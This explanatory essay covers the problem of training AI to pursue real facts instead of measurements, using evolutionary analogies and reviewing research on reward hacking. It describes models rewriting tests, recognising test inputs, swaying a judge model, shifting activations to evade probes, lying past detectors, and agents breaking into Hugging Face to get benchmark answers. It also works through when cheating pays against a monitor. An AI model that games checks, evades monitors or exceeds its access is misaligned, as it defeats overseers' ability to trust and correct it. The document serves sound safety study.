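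## Training an AI to pursue facts instead of measurements

AI developers want to attach a motive to a concept that the system may not have learned yet, which resembles the problem of encoding motives in genes. Their main tool is reward. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries something, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more common. The score can depend only on what the scorer measures, which may not be what the developers care about.

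### A hidden goal and a sensor that the system can alter

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an early statement of the problem by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of an AI that is supposed to put an apricot on a plate. The AI sees the room through a camera, and a person presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate. As long as only a real apricot leads the person to press the button, an AI that learns to get reward also learns to supply apricots. But a more capable AI could get the reward without supplying an apricot, by supplying easily made fakes, pressing the button itself or changing the signal that the button sends.

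Yudkowsky turned this into a toy problem. At first the AI can take only a limited range of actions, and reward exactly matches a hidden variable that stands for the apricot. Then the range widens, and some of the new actions produce reward more easily than supplying apricots does. A successful training method would lead the AI to use its new abilities to supply apricots more effectively. Freezing the AI's learning doesn't count as a solution, because then it couldn't improve. Neither does giving it a sensor that always detects the truth, because a capable AI could put a screen in front of any camera.

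Even a trainer who could reward the right fact would have to specify that fact. *The Pointers Problem*, by John Wentworth, argues that this is hard because people's values refer to latent variables in their own world models, and an AI may have a different world model. Some of these variables are easy to match. Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so an AI that predicts the world well will probably have something like the concept of a tree. But a person may want ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe they are, and no AI can arrange that if ghosts don't exist. Asking people to approve the AI's plans doesn't avoid the problem, because a plan may involve things their world models lack. People in premodern times, for example, had no concept of genetic engineering.

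In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski considers an AI that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. If the AI judges plans by the camera images they will lead to, playing a video of a bridge in front of the camera scores as well as building one. If it instead judges plans by what its world model predicts will exist, it can reject the video plan because it would produce no bridge, much as a mother can reject a pill that would only make her believe her child was safe.

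The labels are still a problem. The AI has to learn what a bridge is from cases that people have labelled, and "whatever people labelled as a bridge" fits those labels at least as well as "a bridge" does. More examples can't rule out the wrong idea, because people would have to label the same example both as a bridge and as not a bridge. Demski suggested asking people about imaginary cases, such as a bridge in a world with nobody to label it. This would require the AI to describe its world model in terms that people understand, which Demski saw as another hard problem.

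### Selection scores the fact, but a trainer scores a measurement

Selection acts on how many descendants an animal actually leaves, so a warbler that raises a cuckoo loses its own brood whether or not anybody notices. An AI's trainer has to rely on a record, which can be wrong. Most animals have the difficulty that the warbler has, which is poor information about the facts that selection acts on. An AI may have the reverse problem, because it may know that its program is wrong while the test records a pass.

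Suppose a trainer sets 1,000 coding tasks and gives one point for each program that passes its tests. In 20 of the tasks, the tests contain a mistake that lets only wrong programs pass. A system that always writes correct programs earns 980 points. One that always writes whatever passes earns 1,000, so training favours it. The other 980 tasks can't correct this, because both systems do equally well on them.

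The trainer could have experts audit some of the programs. Say they check a share *q* of the 20, and a program they catch scores −4 instead of 1. A correct program fails these tests and scores 0, while a cheat earns on average

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−4) = 1 − 5*q*.

Cheating earns more points than not cheating as long as *q* is below 0.2. The cheating system earns a total of 990 points at *q* = 0.1 but only 970 at 0.3. If the auditors also give correct programs the point they deserved, the threshold drops to one-sixth. The trainer doesn't know which 20 tasks have bad tests, so the experts would have to audit about 200 randomly chosen programs to check a fifth of those tasks.

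An audit is also a measurement. Suppose the auditors check every program but recognise only 15% of well-disguised cheats. A disguised cheat then scores 1 − 5 × 0.15 = 0.25 on average, which is still better than the honest zero. Training therefore favours disguised cheats over obvious ones, which lose points. A larger penalty would push the average score for most cheats below zero, but it would not affect cheats that the auditors never recognise. The audited score therefore rewards programs that are either correct or wrong in ways the auditors miss.

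Researchers have run experiments with this structure to study *reward hacking*, which means getting reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on coding problems where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. The model got 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. When a monitor flagged a suspected hack, the model lost 3 points.

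With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, a hack earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and had a 10% chance of a false alarm, so it earned 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 on average. Honest attempts therefore earned more than hacks, but by the same calculation they would earn less if the monitor's accuracy fell below about 83%.

The sum also depends on how often honest work succeeds. Without a monitor, the model ended up hacking in every run on hard problems, when it could initially solve 20% of them. On an easier set, when it could solve 49%, it ended up hacking in 60% of runs. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) similarly found that more models tended to attempt reward hacking on harder tasks.

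### Examples where measurement and fact come apart

American robins reject eggs browner than their own but accept very blue ones, probably because no local parasite lays them. A trainer can try to do better than natural selection by including cases in which the easy measure does not match the intended fact.

This training is meant to prevent *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated the problem in simple video games and found that more varied training could reduce it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues measured how much variety was necessary. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. With standard training, the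 mouse learned to go to the corner and ignore cheese elsewhere, unless the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of the training mazes. In another game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, moving it off the dish 1% of the time was enough.

Their mathematics shows why rare exceptions may not change what the mouse learns. Suppose the best possible average score is 1 and training stops once the mouse's average is within 0.03 of that. If the cheese is away from the corner in only 2% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.02, so training can stop without correcting it.

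Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore had a second program choose mazes with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible score on a maze and the mouse's score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the program gives it more of those mazes. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original mazes were exceptions. The strongest version, which could edit mazes and had access to the best possible score for each, was robust in all three games even when exceptions were far rarer. But in a game with keys and chests, one version that had to estimate the best score did worse than standard training.

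This assumes that the reward is right in the exceptional cases. In the coding example, the 20 exceptional tasks reward the wrong program, so adding more would make things worse. The trainer has to know the truth in the exceptional cases, for instance by planting the faults.

Yudkowsky suggested something similar for the apricot. As the AI gains new ways to get reward, it would also receive a signal that means "that was fake". The trainer would later switch this signal off and see whether the AI still avoided fakes. Yudkowsky worried that the AI might learn only not to interfere with its own reward. Such an AI might not object if somebody else tampered with the button, whereas an AI that wanted apricots would.

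Cases where a measurement doesn't match the fact can also reveal what a trained model is aiming at. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions and told models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by violating them. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks from large software projects but only 2.9% of a set of short puzzles. Some models rewrote the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test inputs or redefined equality so that every comparison came out true.

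This resembles a counterfeit test because it offers a pass to a system with enough information to tell that the pass is worthless. It also has a familiar confound. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for reward hacking, points out that many of the reported cheats corrected a test that really was wrong. A model that does this disobeys the order to leave the tests alone, but it may still be trying to write a correct program. Some of the altered tests also had unintended faults. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 software tasks of one type and 66 of 348 of another because the altered files failed to compile or had similar defects.

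GPT-5 is no longer a current model, and *Coding or Cheating?* concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in earlier ones. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 20 tasks, too few to show that the model wouldn't cheat in an unfamiliar situation. After this sort of training, researchers should look for new kinds of cheating. A model that has learned not to overwrite tests, but writes code that recognises their inputs, has learned to avoid one cheat without learning to aim for a working program.

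### Several independent measures

Reed warblers are harder to fool because they check several features of an egg. A trainer can likewise combine tests, human reviewers and other AI systems to check the programs an AI writes. If three checks each miss 10% of wrong programs, and their mistakes are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% will get past all three. If they all miss the same programs, 10% will get past, and training will favour the kind of wrong program that the checks miss.

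Experiments by Wong and colleagues show how much it matters whether a model can exploit a monitor's mistakes. Their simulated monitors made mistakes at random, so the model had no pattern to exploit. Even a simulated monitor with 70% accuracy prevented hacking as well as or better than real monitors that were at least 70% accurate before training.

One real monitor was a larger language model that judged the small model's code. The small model learned what swayed this judge. Among its hacks, the share with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. The judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. On the same responses, accuracy also dropped by 30% to 34% for three other judges that were not used in the training. The four judges have similar weaknesses, so they are not independent measures, though the more capable judges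 held up better when Wong and colleagues used them in training.

Tests that the model can't see are a more independent check. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting the models read but not change the tests restored their performance, though they could still write code that recognised the test inputs. Hidden tests also stop working if the model finds a way to access them. Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark.

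If a model's scores keep rising on the visible tests but stall on the hidden ones, the model may be learning the tests instead of the task. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that an ordinary mistake can also make a program pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so the paper also checks the code for signs of cheating, such as values copied from the tests. If every measure misses the same problem, the scores will not reveal it.

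### Scoring by later consequences

A rat can learn to avoid a food that makes it ill hours later. A trainer can similarly delay scoring an AI's action until its results are clearer. For example, a fake apricot might fool somebody who sees it through a camera, but not somebody who tries to eat it.

Testing a finished program on new inputs is a modest version of this. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a manual check of 700 solutions written by a model trained on coding problems. Sixty contained a hack, usually memorised answers to the sample inputs, and 59 of them failed all the hidden tests. The other passed, but it also contained a correct general method. Hacks of this kind would therefore get almost no reward if the reward were based on the hidden tests.

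A later test can still be wrong. About 5.27% of the tests in the model's training data had the wrong expected answer. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, so with one wrong test in 20, a correct program would score 0.95. This does little harm if every attempt at the problem loses the same 0.05, because training compares the attempts with one another. But a program that happened to match the wrong expected answer would gain 0.05 over a correct one on that test.

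Waiting months instead of seconds to score software would reveal more, such as whether it was easy to maintain, but it would slow training and make it harder to tell which decision had caused a failure. Rats inherit a bias that links illness to taste, and a trainer would need a similarly good guess about which decisions to blame. A delayed score is also still a measurement. If the trainer counted customers' complaints over the following year, a system could do well by making it harder to complain, and it would have a year to do so. A trainer could check for this by following some projects well beyond the scoring date. If they tended to go wrong soon after that date, the system would have learned to make things last only until they were scored.

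### Rewarding or reading internal representations

In Byrnes's theory of the brain, inborn circuits receive signals from predictors that read the learned world model, so reward can depend on what a person thinks as well as what they sense. AI developers can try something similar because they can record a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it works. They can then train a small program, called a *probe*, to read a particular fact from the activations, such as whether the model is lying.

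This is one approach to *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses a distinction from 2021 to explain the central difficulty. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents about the world, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. They give the same answers whenever the person is right. The hope is that a probe can detect the model's own view even when its answers don't express it.

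In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train a model to make fewer false claims. A stronger model with web search first labelled claims as true or false, and the probes learned to predict these labels from activations. Other probes then rewarded the model for retracting or correcting its mistakes, at about a ninetieth of the cost of the stronger model. The full system made 58% fewer false claims. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model itself making fewer mistakes. The other 48 depended on running the probes alongside the model. Of these, 35 came from putting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which seemed to help it avoid further mistakes, and 13 came from the corrections themselves.

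During training, the reward probes read the activations of the original model rather than those of the model being trained. The model being trained therefore could not earn reward by changing its own activations, but it could still write text that misled the original model. The probes' accuracy was also limited by the accuracy of the labels they had learned from.

In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave (2025, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*) based training rewards on 2 points for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a lie earns 2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t* points on average, which is more than the truth earns only when *t* is below one-third. Their detectors caught between 35% and 99.8% of the lies in the original data, so honesty should always have earned more, though only slightly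 at the lowest detection rate.

But a model can tell lies that the detector tends to miss. When models learned by trying out their own answers, some ended up lying more than 85% of the time. Training produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if the training kept the model close to an honest starting point. Models that learned only from a fixed set of answers lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, probably because they had less chance to discover what the detector missed.

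Wong and colleagues saw this happen in stages. When they penalised hacks that a probe detected, their model first found hacks that the probe already missed. Its activations shifted only later, causing the probe to miss more. Dropping flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them prevented the shift, though the model still learned hacks that the probe couldn't detect. Strong penalties also led some models to give only wrong answers that kept the probe's score low, which happened in 40% of runs in the most extreme setting.

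Researchers can detect this kind of shift by running the probe on the same text with the original model and the trained one. If the probe raises fewer alarms on the trained model, the activations have changed so that the probe misses some of what it used to flag. It is also a bad sign if alarms become rarer while people find as much cheating as before.

Developers can avoid creating this pressure by reading a model's activations without basing rewards on them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. However, the training rewarded accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions,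 so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model is hiding knowledge or no longer has it by checking its activations for a sign of recognition, much as some forensic tests do with suspects. This sign remained when models concealed what they knew, but fell to the level seen for unfamiliar items when other training had removed the knowledge.

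Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed *reward models* (the systems that score AI answers in training) would favour, then asked four teams, who did not know this, to work out what was wrong with it. This tested whether investigators could uncover a hidden aim. Because such a model is deliberately trained to pursue the measurement, researchers can check an auditing method against a known answer. In an automated version of this kind of exercise, AI investigators did better when they had the descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method.

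These tools are becoming more important because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully explaining how models work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already uses such tools in some monitoring, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

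### Relying on concepts learned from language

A man has to learn from other people what a biological father is before he can want to be one. Similarly, language models learn what people mean by "correct", "cheating" and "a fake apricot" from large amounts of text, usually before any reward training. The trainer may only need to connect the right concept to what the model does, rather than build it from scored examples. Language also makes Demski's imaginary cases easier to use, since a trainer can ask a model whether a bridge would still be a bridge in a world without people.

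Zhong and colleagues found that changing only the wording of the prompt could greatly reduce cheating. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time when the prompt told it to write the function and leave the tests alone. When the prompt also told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong, it cheated 1% of the time. The same change reduced cheating by o3, another OpenAI model, from over 85% to 33%. Stricter wording helped much less on large software projects, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%. Giving it a way to stop and ask for human help then lowered the rate to 9%, but this helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

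In many cases, GPT-5 could evidently detect that a test contradicted the instructions. But the experiment doesn't show that its goal was a correct program. Its goal may have been to follow the prompt, and the looser prompts didn't specify what to do about a faulty test. A Himba father who gives cattle to another man's child may likewise be following a rule.

Developers are trying to make such concepts guide behaviour more widely. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes "model spec midtraining", in which a model first learns what is in the document that sets out how it should behave. Anthropic reports that this improves how the model generalises from later training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tells a model during training how good its evaluator is, using evaluators that range from poor to good. The hope is that the model can then act as if an ideal evaluator were judging it,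 although none ever has. This could fail if the model's idea of an ideal evaluator is only a person who is harder to fool.

Later rewards could also undo what a model has learned from language. *It's Just a Small Weapon* studies this risk by rewarding models for misbehaving after developers have trained them to have a particular character. Wong and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models that learned simple hacks went on to more complex ones, and some became misaligned in other ways. The clearest warning would be a model that submits a program even though it can explain exactly why the program is wrong. That model would have the concept of a correct program but would be pursuing something else.

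### Two readings of the evolutionary analogy

The analogy with evolution can be read as a warning about proxies. Male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles, reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks, and male mice spare pups according to the number of days since mating. People who grow up together tend to lose sexual interest in each other even when they know they are unrelated. Selection depended on how many real descendants these animals left, yet it mostly produced responses to cues. A trainer who scores an AI on a cue has less reason to expect a motive aimed at the fact.

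This warning applies less to systems that can learn to use new kinds of evidence. A language model can represent what a test is for and detect when the test is broken, whereas there is no evidence that the beetle had a concept of a female beyond her colour and texture.

Human concern for unseen facts supports a more hopeful view, in which an AI's training is more like a childhood than like the evolution of a species. Most people say they would refuse the experience machine, children want their own teddy bear and not a perfect copy, and some men want a child to be biologically theirs. People develop these motives during their lives, probably with help from rewards that depend on cues such as faces, voices and touch. Training by measurement can therefore produce concern for real things, at least in human brains.

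A child, however, has few ways to tamper with its rewards while its motives are forming. An AI in training may make thousands of attempts at problems that share a scoring flaw, and each time it exploits the flaw, it becomes more likely to do so again. People are also less resistant when they find a shortcut to reward, as cigarette addiction shows.

The human cases also don't show that training produces concern for the *intended* thing. Selection favoured people who left descendants, and some of them came to care whether a queen had owned a goblet. That motive concerns a real fact, but not one that selection depended on. Similarly, an AI might come to want the reward button pressed, and reject a signal that only made it seem pressed. Its goal would concern a real fact, but would still give it no reason to put an apricot on the plate.
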